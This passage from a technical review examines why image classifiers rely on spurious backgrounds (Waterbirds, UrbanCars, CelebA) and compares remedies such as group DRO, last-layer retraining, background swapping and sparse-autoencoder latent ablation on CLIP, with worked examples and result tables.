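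The experiments don't support the idea that ordinary training fails on Waterbirds because networks are too large. Size did harm when the researchers weighted the groups equally, but without the weighting the worst group did badly at every size. Errors on 5% of the images add little to the average loss, so even a small model can keep that loss low while getting many of them wrong. Using the background may even reduce the loss if the core features are noisy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression, where some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the error on data from the same source.

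### Simple features and starved gradients

In the two-weight model, training favors the background because its value is set to 1 and the core feature's to 0.3. Photographs have no such preset values, so the model doesn't explain what makes a lake easier to learn than a beak.

Training settles on the background because of its simplicity, according to Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, while two classes that alternate in five bands require four.

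Each image in one of their datasets has a handwritten digit in the top half and a small CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to predict the label. To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one half among the test images, which breaks its link with the label. The network's performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits, but its outputs were essentially unchanged when they shuffled the vehicles, so it had used only the digits.

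Shah and colleagues found the same in artificial data where the simple feature could reach only 95% accuracy and the complicated ones 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and so did worse even on test data from the same source. Shah and colleagues conjecture that backgrounds are the simple feature in real photographs. Their definition of simplicity works for a coordinate in an artificial dataset, but it is hard to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a lake. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations were confined to partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. They define a feature rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and establish the bias there.

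The name for the drying up of the core weight's gradient is gradient starvation. It comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

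$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger background would leave the trained network using the beak less. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof treats the network as so wide that its output is linear in its weights, and it includes a penalty on large weights. In the two-weight model such a penalty makes the shortfall permanent, because a core feature worth only 0.3 needs a large weight to take over.

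The remedy it proposes, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores instead of large weights. In the two-weight model, this would reduce the background weight to zero. The penalty makes the same score best for every image, and a bird gets the same score on a lake and in a forest only if the score depends on the core feature alone.

The memorisation and simplicity accounts fit together less well than their shared examples suggest. On the memorisation account, a large network trained on Shah and colleagues' noisy data should rely on the complicated features, which leave nothing to memorise, rather than the simple one, which leaves about 5% of the examples. The networks relied on the simple feature. But simplicity can't be the full explanation either. In one of their simulations, Sagawa and Raghunathan's group made the spurious and core features equally easy to learn and varied only how noisy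 they were. Large models still relied on the spurious feature, provided it was less noisy and exceptions were rare. Both effects probably operate in photographs, but Waterbirds can't separate them, because its scenes are plausibly both simpler and less noisy than its birds.

The papers also disagree about penalties on large weights. *Gradient Starvation* found that ordinary weight penalties did not make its network use a second feature in a small two-dimensional example. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and Hashimoto's group found that a very strong penalty cut the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and misclassified more of them. The same penalty helped when they combined it with group DRO, a training method that keeps shifting emphasis towards whichever group currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy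 then reached 84.6%, and 90.5% with an extra adjustment for the small groups. Limiting memorisation helps only if the training objective also emphasises the exceptions.

### Replacing only the head

Shah and colleagues concluded that a network can remain insensitive to complicated features, and *Gradient Starvation* describes how a network can fail to learn predictive features. If a network trained on Waterbirds never learned what a waterbird looks like, fixing it would require retraining the whole network. But Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only the last layer is enough on Waterbirds.

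They first trained three networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the scene matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Then they tested each one on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds pasted onto plain grey:

| Scene matches bird in training | Worst group, scenes present | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

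The third network had never been trained on a bird with the wrong scene. It failed badly when the scene conflicted with the bird, but when the scene was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores for a whole image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the scene alone, as expected from the formula for the head in the first section. A wrong scene can therefore outweigh a bird that the network encodes well.

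So they kept the network and replaced its head, a method they called deep feature reweighting. They first trained the whole network on all the data in the ordinary way. Then they froze everything below the head and trained a new head on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. The new head is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. For Waterbirds, they took the balanced images from the validation set, trained ten heads on different random selections, and averaged them.

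Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The ordinary network's 74.9% was already higher than the 60.0% reported for the 2019 network, but this figure depends a good deal on tuning. Group DRO reached 91.4%, but it requires group labels for every training image. The method also worked on ImageNet-9, where a new head trained on images with random backgrounds made an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 clearly more accurate on such images and slightly less accurate on the original photographs.

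The experiment is strong evidence that the network had encoded the core features all along and that the head was combining them badly. However, the Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes. The experiment therefore shows that training on Waterbirds left the bird features intact, but it doesn't show that this training would have produced them on its own.

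Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with zeros and ones on top and other digits, clothes or vehicles below. When the top half always matched the label, the networks got 0% on the worst group. A new final layer could still classify the lower half accurately when it showed digits or clothes. With cars and trucks below, the combination Shah and colleagues had used, this worked well only if the top half sometimes didn't match the label in training. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore be real, but it seems to need a perfect correlation and a very large difference in difficulty between the two halves.

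The second qualification is that the new head must be trained on images that break the correlation between bird and background. Without them, the data won't favour a head that uses the bird over one that uses the background, even if the network encodes the bird well.

### Cues that have already spread

A better head may remove the background's influence or only outweigh it. By the last layer, a network has mixed information from across the image, so the lake may have changed the activations at the bird's own location. *Inference Dynamics* tests this layer by layer.

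The test runs the same network on an original image and on a copy with the cue removed or replaced. On Waterbirds the cue is the background. The researchers then pick a layer, replace the original run's activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, and run the remaining layers. If this changes the output as much as removing the cue from the image does, the cue's influence at that layer is still at the cue's location. If the output changes little, the influence has moved elsewhere.

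They define two measures. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes at layer $l$:

$$W_l = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{score after the swap at layer } l}{\text{original score} - \text{score without the cue}}$$

Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the lake and 5 without it. If swapping the lake's activations at an early layer gives 5.3, then $W_l$ is $2.7/3 = 0.9$. If the same swap at a late layer gives 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1. Locality is the share of the total difference between the two runs' activations that lies at the cue's own location. It measures how far the cue's effect on the activations has spread, whether or not that effect changes the answer.

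Evidence lock-in begins at the layer where withdrawability falls below a threshold and stays below it for several layers. The researchers tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two misleading cues, the scene and an object that tends to appear beside the car. Locality fell before withdrawability in 80 to 89% of cases. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93% of cases, typically about 60% of the way through the network. Correcting activations at the best layer before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than correcting them at the best layer after it.

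Evidence Reset, a correction method based on this finding, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small trained parts. One predicts a layer before lock-in for each image, and the other replaces the activations at the cue's location with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. The cue residual, used to compare it with other methods, is the distance between the corrected and cue-free predictions, divided by that distance before correction. Lower is better.

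| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, cue residual | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, cue residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

Last-layer retraining closes most of the accuracy gap on Waterbirds but removes only a modest part of the background's influence on the predictions. It can thus change which class scores highest while the background continues to shift the scores. This is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the network has learned the core features, but it is evidence against the idea that only the last layer needs fixing.

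These numbers are weaker than they look. Evidence Reset is trained to reproduce the cue-free prediction, and the residual measures how closely it does so, so its low residual partly reflects its training objective. The residual's scale is also hard to take literally, since by definition an uncorrected network should score exactly 1, but the table gives 0.89. And some lock-in is nearly inevitable in a standard vision transformer. Its head uses a separate global entry in the last layer that belongs to no part of the image. The swap never touches that entry, so swapping the lake's activations at the last layer can't change the answer. The experiment does add evidence of how early in the network the swap begins to lose its effect.

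In the experiment, the network always processes the lake through its early layers, and the swap comes too late to undo this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network keeps responding to a lake that is no longer in the photograph, though the paper's subtitle, which says that classifiers keep using cues after they are removed, could suggest it. Lock-in means only that changing the activations at the cue's original location no longer removes its influence, not that the influence is irreversible. Training the method requires matched images with and without the cue, and even at test time it requires a mask marking where the cue is.

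With such a mask, one can also simply delete the background. When the researchers did this, worst-group accuracy was 85.7%, well below Evidence Reset's. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, got about 94% from an ordinarily trained network by putting the birds on plain grey. The two teams edited the images differently, and the gap between their results suggests that how one removes the background matters about as much as the choice of method.

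### Manufacturing the exceptions

Last-layer retraining, group weighting and group DRO all need some birds on the wrong scene. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make these images themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. Label a few hundred images by dividing each into a 16-by-16 grid and marking the squares that contain the object. Train a small detector on these labels and use it to separate object from background in the whole training set.
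2. Fill the hole in each background with an image-generating network, so that it becomes a complete scene without the object.
3. While training the classifier, paste each object onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, shifting and rotating the object a little.

To choose the background, the method first picks a class at random and then picks a scene from that class's images. Even if every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, half of the new waterbirds will end up in a forest. In the two-weight model, the background's agreement with the label drops from 95% to 50% and its first gradient from 0.45 to zero, while the core feature's gradient stays at 0.15. The labels for the grid squares replace the missing exceptions. They mark which part of the picture is the bird, which the class labels don't, but they don't mark which scenes are misleading.

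For Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer labelled 287 images. On the full training set, their background-swapping method had the best worst-group accuracy, more than two points above the 90.7% of last-layer retraining. When they removed all 240 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training, 27.6% with group DRO, 15.1% with last-layer retraining and 92.2% with background swapping. Kirichenko and colleagues had shown that a network trained without such images still encodes the birds, but last-layer retraining scored low here because there were no images from which a new head could learn to use that information.

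An earlier method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, which also makes new images but needs exact outlines of every object, came second with 79.1%. CLIP, which can classify images from text descriptions without further training, scored only 31.5% on the worst group. So its very large and varied training set did not stop it from relying on the background, at least with the descriptions the researchers used.

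Filling the holes with the image's average colour reduced the method's performance by only about two points. Marking too many squares as bird did little harm, but marking only the squares that the bird filled completely did a lot, probably because pieces of waterbird then remained in the water scenes.

Spurious Vehicles, a set of artificial images that Roder and Schweighofer made for the paper, is closer to the case of asphalt and grass. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. In training, each type of vehicle appears in two of the settings and shares both with one other type. In the test images, the pairs of settings are swapped. During training, a network can therefore use the setting to narrow the answer to two types, but it has to use the vehicle itself to choose between them. In the test images, the setting always suggests the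 wrong two types.

| | Worst group | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.5% | 37.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 9.2% | 54.9% |
| Group DRO | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Chang and co-authors, exact outlines | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| Background swapping, trained detector | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| Background swapping, exact outlines | 90.1% | 96.3% |

Random guessing among four vehicles would give 25% accuracy. Each figure comes from three runs. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied widely between runs, but the gap between the methods is far larger than that variation. The networks still used the road when they had to tell a sedan from a minivan, which agrees with the small effect of finer labels on the background gap in ImageNet-9.

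The results are less impressive on Spawrious, an existing set of generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. On its hardest version, worst-group accuracy was 64.3% with background swapping, 51.3% with ordinary training and 79.9% with CLIP. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that the task is easy for CLIP because dogs are so common in its training photographs.

Background swapping works only if one already knows that the misleading cue lies outside the object and can identify the object. It can also produce unrealistic images, such as a minivan in the sky. On ImageNet-9, training on pasted images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Waterbirds can't be used to measure this effect because its test images are also birds pasted onto scenes.

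## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP: finding and switching off background features

Another way to reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds is to remove background information from its activations, without changing the photographs (as background swapping does) or the final layer (as last-layer retraining does). This would be easy if some neurons responded only to the background and others only to the bird.

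Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, froze three networks pretrained on other images and trained a linear classifier on each network's activations for the Waterbirds photographs. They also measured how strongly each last-layer neuron depended on pixels inside the bird's outline compared with pixels outside it. With a ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 of 2,048 neurons that depended most on the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With DINOv2, the same selection lowered it from 88.5% to 79.8%, so single neurons in that network seem to respond to both the bird and the background.

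A linear classifier could still predict both the bird type and the scene from the activations, so the researchers looked for a linear transformation that would separate the two. They used an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs the input from the encoding. Theirs encoded each activation as three lists of numbers. They trained the first list to predict the bird type and the second to predict the scene, while the third held whatever else the decoder needed. A penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the first two lists. Because the two labels are correlated in the training set, the researchers repeated the rarer images until all four combinations of bird type and scene were equally common.

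With ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the bird list alone reached 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, which rose to 81.7% when the researchers then kept only the 20 directions in which that list varied most. Classifiers trained on the original activations of images with balanced scenes reached 82.9%. So the background could be removed almost completely, but this required a scene label for every training image, a specially trained transformation and another round of filtering.

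Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels and need them only afterwards, to find which of its dictionary entries respond to the background.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $a$, a list of $d$ numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with many more than $d$ entries. Each entry is a latent. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. The encoder computes how strongly each latent is active:

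$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active with a positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for latent $i$. Apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, this is the formula from the first section for an activation as a sum of feature vectors. If training goes well, $d_i$ estimates one feature vector $\phi_i$, and $f_i$ estimates how strongly that feature is present in the image.

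Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term measures how much of the activation the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second penalizes every active latent in proportion to its strength, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, there would be infinitely many ways to write 768 numbers as a sum of tens of thousands of vectors, and no reason for any of them to match what is in the photograph. Researchers usually also fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors long.

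The sparsity penalty also pushes latent strengths slightly below their true values. Suppose the true strength of a latent is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Lowering it to 2.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training favours the lower value. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly.

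### An example with three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and encodes four features, with these decoder vectors. The encoder uses the same vectors, so it computes the dot product of each with the activation. A photograph of a truck on a road gives the activation (3, 0, 2).

| Latent | Decoder vector | Dot product with (3, 0, 2) | Strength after TopK, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
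| Beak | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Asphalt | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 |

The grass vector overlaps with the asphalt vector, so the grass latent gets a dot product of 1.2 although there is no grass in the picture. TopK discards it, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), which matches the input exactly. A ReLU autoencoder would need a bias of −1.2 or lower on the grass latent to get the same result.

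Suppose the truck class has the weights (1, 0, 0.5) in the head. The truck score is 3 + 1 = 4, and one point of it comes from the road. Setting the asphalt latent to zero, which researchers call an ablation, gives the activation (3, 0, 0) and a score of 3. The head's weights stay the same, so the head would still use asphalt if the latent were restored. Setting the third neuron to zero would also have removed the asphalt signal, but in other photographs it would have removed part of the grass signal.

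Real reconstructions are imperfect, and replacing $a$ with $\hat a$ would change the network's output even if nobody touched a latent. Stevens and colleagues therefore compute the error $a - \hat a$, change the latent, decode, and add the error back. For a latent set to zero, the whole procedure amounts to

$$a' = a - f_i\,d_i.$$

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. The activation (0, 1.6, 1.2) could be grass at strength 2, or a beak at 1.6 together with asphalt at 1.2. Both reconstruct it exactly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the first and $2.8\lambda$ for the second, so training favours grass even if the photograph shows a bird on a road.

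### What a latent's name is worth

The autoencoder's latents are identified only by number. To name one, researchers look for what the images or patches that activate it most strongly have in common. They can also compute the latent's activation at every patch of a photograph and overlay the values on the picture. This activation map shows whether a latent that is active on photographs of dogs responds to the dog or to the lawn around it.

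Both names are guesses. Stevens and colleagues found a latent in DINOv2 that was active on pictures related to Brazil, such as Rio de Janeiro and the national flag. But the ImageNet photographs on which it was most active showed lamps. Many other names could also prove wrong when checked on different pictures.

Ablating a latent is a better test of its name, because the name implies what should change. In one of the researchers' examples, a classifier using CLIP's activations correctly identified a blue jay in a photograph. When they suppressed a latent that seemed to respond to blue feathers, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another example, they trained a head on DINOv2's activations to label what each patch of a photograph shows. When they suppressed a latent that seemed to respond to sand, the labels for the sandy patches changed to "earth,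 ground" and "water", and the rest of the picture kept its labels.

These cases are hand-picked, and Stevens and colleagues say that finding latents worth manipulating still takes manual exploration. But the cases show that a surface can have a latent that researchers can switch off without changing much else.

### Switching off the scene in CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to reduce CLIP's errors this way. They used a version of CLIP with 12 layers and 768 activations per patch, and trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on each layer. They trained some on ImageNet photographs and others on the images from the task itself.

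The autoencoders used many latents to describe each image patch. Typically 300 to 700 were active, compared with 20 to 50 per word or word fragment in comparable autoencoders for the language model GPT-2. Many latents also had little effect on CLIP's predictions. The researchers took 12,000 latents from the last layer, forced each one to a very high value, and measured how strongly this concentrated CLIP's predictions on a few words from a list of 5,000. Only 1,322 passed their threshold. A latent that favoured several words equally would pass only if there were fewer than ten of them. Steering a quarter of the latents reached about 11% of the words in the list, compared with about 1% for steering a quarter of the individual neurons.

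For the background experiment, the researchers split the training images by whether the confounder $A$ was present, and selected every latent $j$ for which

$$\text{mean of } f_j \text{ with } A \;>\; \text{mean of } f_j \text{ without } A \;+\; \tau.$$

They then set all the selected latents to zero in one layer at a time and had CLIP classify the images from text descriptions. They tried thresholds $\tau$ from one millionth to 1 on validation images. Under a strict criterion, they chose the threshold with the best overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed criterion, they let the other groups lose up to 4% accuracy if the worst group gained.

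Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to tell men from women, and blond hair was the confounder.

| | Worst group before | Strict criterion, best layer | Relaxed criterion, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |

The gains under the strict criterion are small. The Waterbirds test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, and the gain is 14 of those photographs. On CelebA it is six out of 180. Each gain is also the best result from 12 layers and several autoencoders. For Waterbirds, the paper's main table lists the worst-group accuracy of 24.6% with an overall accuracy of 72.0%, but the full results show that these came from two different autoencoders. The autoencoder that reached 24.6% had an overall accuracy of 69.0%, up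 from 68.8%. In half the layers, the strict criterion changed nothing.

The relaxed result on Waterbirds is more convincing because neighbouring layers agree. Worst-group accuracy rose to 34.0% at layer 3 and 33.2% at layer 6, and overall accuracy didn't fall. Ablating random latents changed worst-group accuracy by at most half a point, and ablating neurons chosen by the same rule never changed the Waterbirds numbers. So the selected latents captured scene information that the neurons didn't isolate. But a worst-group accuracy of 36.6% is still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

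Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse feature such as a landscape is easiest to isolate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, and a local one such as hair colour in later layers. This fits the finding in *Inference Dynamics* that swapping out the background stops working about 60% of the way through a network. The suggestion remains a conjecture because it is based on only two tasks.

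### Why the selection rule may pick the bird as well

The selection rule probably explains some of the weak result on Waterbirds. The training set has 1,241 photographs with water, 1,057 of them of waterbirds, and 3,554 with land, 56 of them of waterbirds. A latent that responds to webbed feet, with strength 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, would have a mean of 1,057/1,241 = 0.852 on water and 56/3,554 = 0.016 on land, a difference of 0.836. A latent that responds perfectly to water would have a difference of 1. Any threshold below 0.836 would therefore switch off both latents, and in practice the feet latent may well respond more strongly than the water latent.

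Kirichenko and colleagues had the reverse problem when they trained networks on Waterbirds to predict the scene instead of the bird. The networks did well on scenes without birds and poorly when the bird and the scene conflicted. In this training set, a search for either the bird or the background also finds the other.

The rule as written is also one-sided, because the confounder is water and the rule therefore selects latents that respond more to water than to land. The worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land, where the misleading background is land.

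The same paper makes a cleaner comparison using typographic attacks, in which a word such as "tiger" written across a photograph can make CLIP answer "tiger". Joseph and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and made a copy of each with such a word on it. Because the two sets differed only in the writing, latents for stripes or whiskers should not have passed the threshold. They also added latents whose decoder vectors pointed in a similar direction to those already selected. Switching off the resulting 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary, raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. The same method could be applied to backgrounds by comparing each object on matching and mismatched scenes, as in ImageNet-9.

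### Fifty labelled photographs

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented a simpler version with larger gains in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, at a conference in Bruges in April 2026. They trained two older networks, ResNet-50 and the much shallower AlexNet, on the task, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations just below the head. On a small set of labelled images, they computed the correlation between each latent's strength and the presence of the confounder. They set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, decoded, and passed the outputs to the unchanged head.

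Correlation and difference in means are close relatives. If a share $p$ of the images contains the confounder and latent $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, then

$$\rho_j = \frac{(\text{mean with} - \text{mean without})\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_j}.$$

The correlation therefore measures the difference relative to the latent's overall variation. A weak latent that consistently follows the background can rank above a strong one that follows it less consistently, whereas a fixed threshold on the difference is more likely to select the strong one.

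The choice of labelled images probably matters more. Ahsan and colleagues used equal numbers from all four groups, so a latent for webbed feet has the same mean activation on water as on land and is not switched off. They also tried only waterbirds, half on water and half on land, which has the same effect. With 25 photographs from each of these two groups, the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 on Waterbirds rose from 67.9% to 81.8%.

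The table compares muting latents with last-layer retraining when both use labels from all four groups. The other dataset contains photographs of skin lesions, with coloured bandages on half of the benign lesions and almost none of the malignant ones.

| Worst-group accuracy | Before | Muting, 25 labels per group | Retraining, 25 labels per group | Muting, 200 per group | Retraining, 200 per group |
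|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

Muting works with few labels because it only has to rank latents, whereas retraining has to fit new weights. With more labels, retraining matched or beat muting everywhere except on the skin lesions with ResNet-50. Muting also needs a head that already uses the object. In the example with three neurons, a truck class that gave wheels almost no weight would have almost no score left after muting. AlexNet on Waterbirds may be such a case, since a new head did better than the old one with the background latents muted.

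The retraining baseline looks weak. It reached 83.4% with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, while Kirichenko and colleagues got 92.9% with the same method and type of network. The test set had only 100 photographs per group, so one percentage point in the table is a single photograph. Accuracy rose sharply with the first few muted latents and then stayed level until more than 70% were off. Ahsan and colleagues take this as evidence that the autoencoder separates the shortcut from the rest, but it could also mean that most latents contributed little to the scores. A control with randomly chosen latents would help to interpret this finding, but there was none.

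### Seeds, splitting and absorption

If a sparse autoencoder's latents were the network's own features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights (seeds) should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only about 30% of their latents. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that such a dictionary of latents is a useful way to break up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

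The usual measure of agreement between two dictionaries matches each latent in one to the latent in the other with the most similar decoder direction, then averages the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that all the matched decoder vectors point in the same direction. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to the training method raises this score for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. Archetypal autoencoders, a variant designed to be more stable, seemed to agree across seeds, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that both runs had started from the same dictionary, so the comparison didn't test whether different starting points converge.

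Comparing seeds also shows that a plausible name proves little about a latent. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with autoencoders trained on a copy of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the random copy, few latents reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained with a new seed. An automatic naming procedure still found descriptions for them that predicted well when they would be active.

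Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can divide the scene among different latents. This matters more for a claim such as "latent 4,017 is the asphalt latent" than for the effect of switching off a whole set of latents, because the different sets can still remove much the same information. Ahsan and colleagues repeated their experiments with three seeds, retraining the autoencoder each time, and worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds usually varied by about a percentage point.

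A larger dictionary may split a smaller one's single grass latent into separate latents for lawns, dry grass and grass in shadow. If someone switches off only the lawn latent, the classifier will still use grass through the others, and they may wrongly conclude that grass doesn't matter much. Also switching off latents with similar decoder vectors, as Joseph and colleagues did for writing, partly solves this problem.

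Absorption is harder to fix, and background confounders make it more likely. Suppose a layer encodes "dog" and "grass" as perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a photograph contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents add $2\lambda$ to the training loss. A single latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength 1.41 and adds only $1.41\lambda$. If dogs nearly always appear on grass, training therefore favours a combined latent, and the pure grass latent stays off in the photographs where grass contributes to the prediction "dog". The images that activate the grass latent most strongly would still show lawns, so its label would be correct but incomplete. Ablating it would not change the activations for the dog photographs, while ablating the combined latent would remove the dog as well as the grass. TopK autoencoders have the same problem, because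 they limit the number of active latents and a combined latent counts as one instead of two.

Work on language models has documented both effects. How often they occur with backgrounds is unclear, because neither Joseph's nor Ahsan's group tested for them.

### Latents against simpler tools

A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen activations, is the obvious standard of comparison. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used ImageNet photographs to train one probe on a network's original activations and another on a sparse autoencoder's latents. They tested both probes on new photographs and on three harder datasets with the same classes.

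| Accuracy | DINOv2 | DINOv2, latents | CLIP | CLIP, latents | ResNet | ResNet, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2% | 83.8% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| New photographs | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Pencil sketches | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 28.8% | 25.4% |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 58.2% | 61.8% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 55.8% | 27.3% | 23.2% |

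The latents did better than the original activations on unfamiliar images in only seven of 15 comparisons, although Olson and colleagues describe them as doing better. The largest change was a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on paintings and cartoons, perhaps because the autoencoder was trained on photographs. The probe on the latents also has many more weights, and the researchers concede that more tuning might have improved the results for the original activations. The latents are clearly easier to interpret than the neurons. Across all the layers of DINOv2, 479 latents were each active on almost exactly the ImageNet classes in one broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, but no neurons were.

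Unlike the work above, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) directly compares ways of removing background features. It used the same version of CLIP as Joseph's group, but with a trained linear head. This model classified 48% of waterbirds on land correctly. Ablating background latents raised this to 53% with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and to 56% with a variant of TopK. SpLiCE, an older method that writes CLIP's final output as a sum of words and lets a person strike out words such as "bamboo" and "forest", did better than either autoencoder, at 60%. The paper's own method, a dictionary that spans several layers, reached 71%. Ablating randomly chosen active latents lowered accuracy to 22%, so even a gain of five points takes some care in choosing latents.

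Methods that don't use sparse autoencoders also work on Waterbirds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identified the ten components of each vision transformer most associated with locations but not with birds, and replaced their outputs with the average over the dataset. Both worst-group and average accuracy rose in every model tested. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) used matrix factorisation to split CLIP's output into parts, and removing the background parts improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%.

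The cheapest rival is missing from most of these comparisons. One could train a linear probe to tell water from land on a balanced set of images, scale its weights to a vector $v$ of length 1, and remove that single direction from every activation:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

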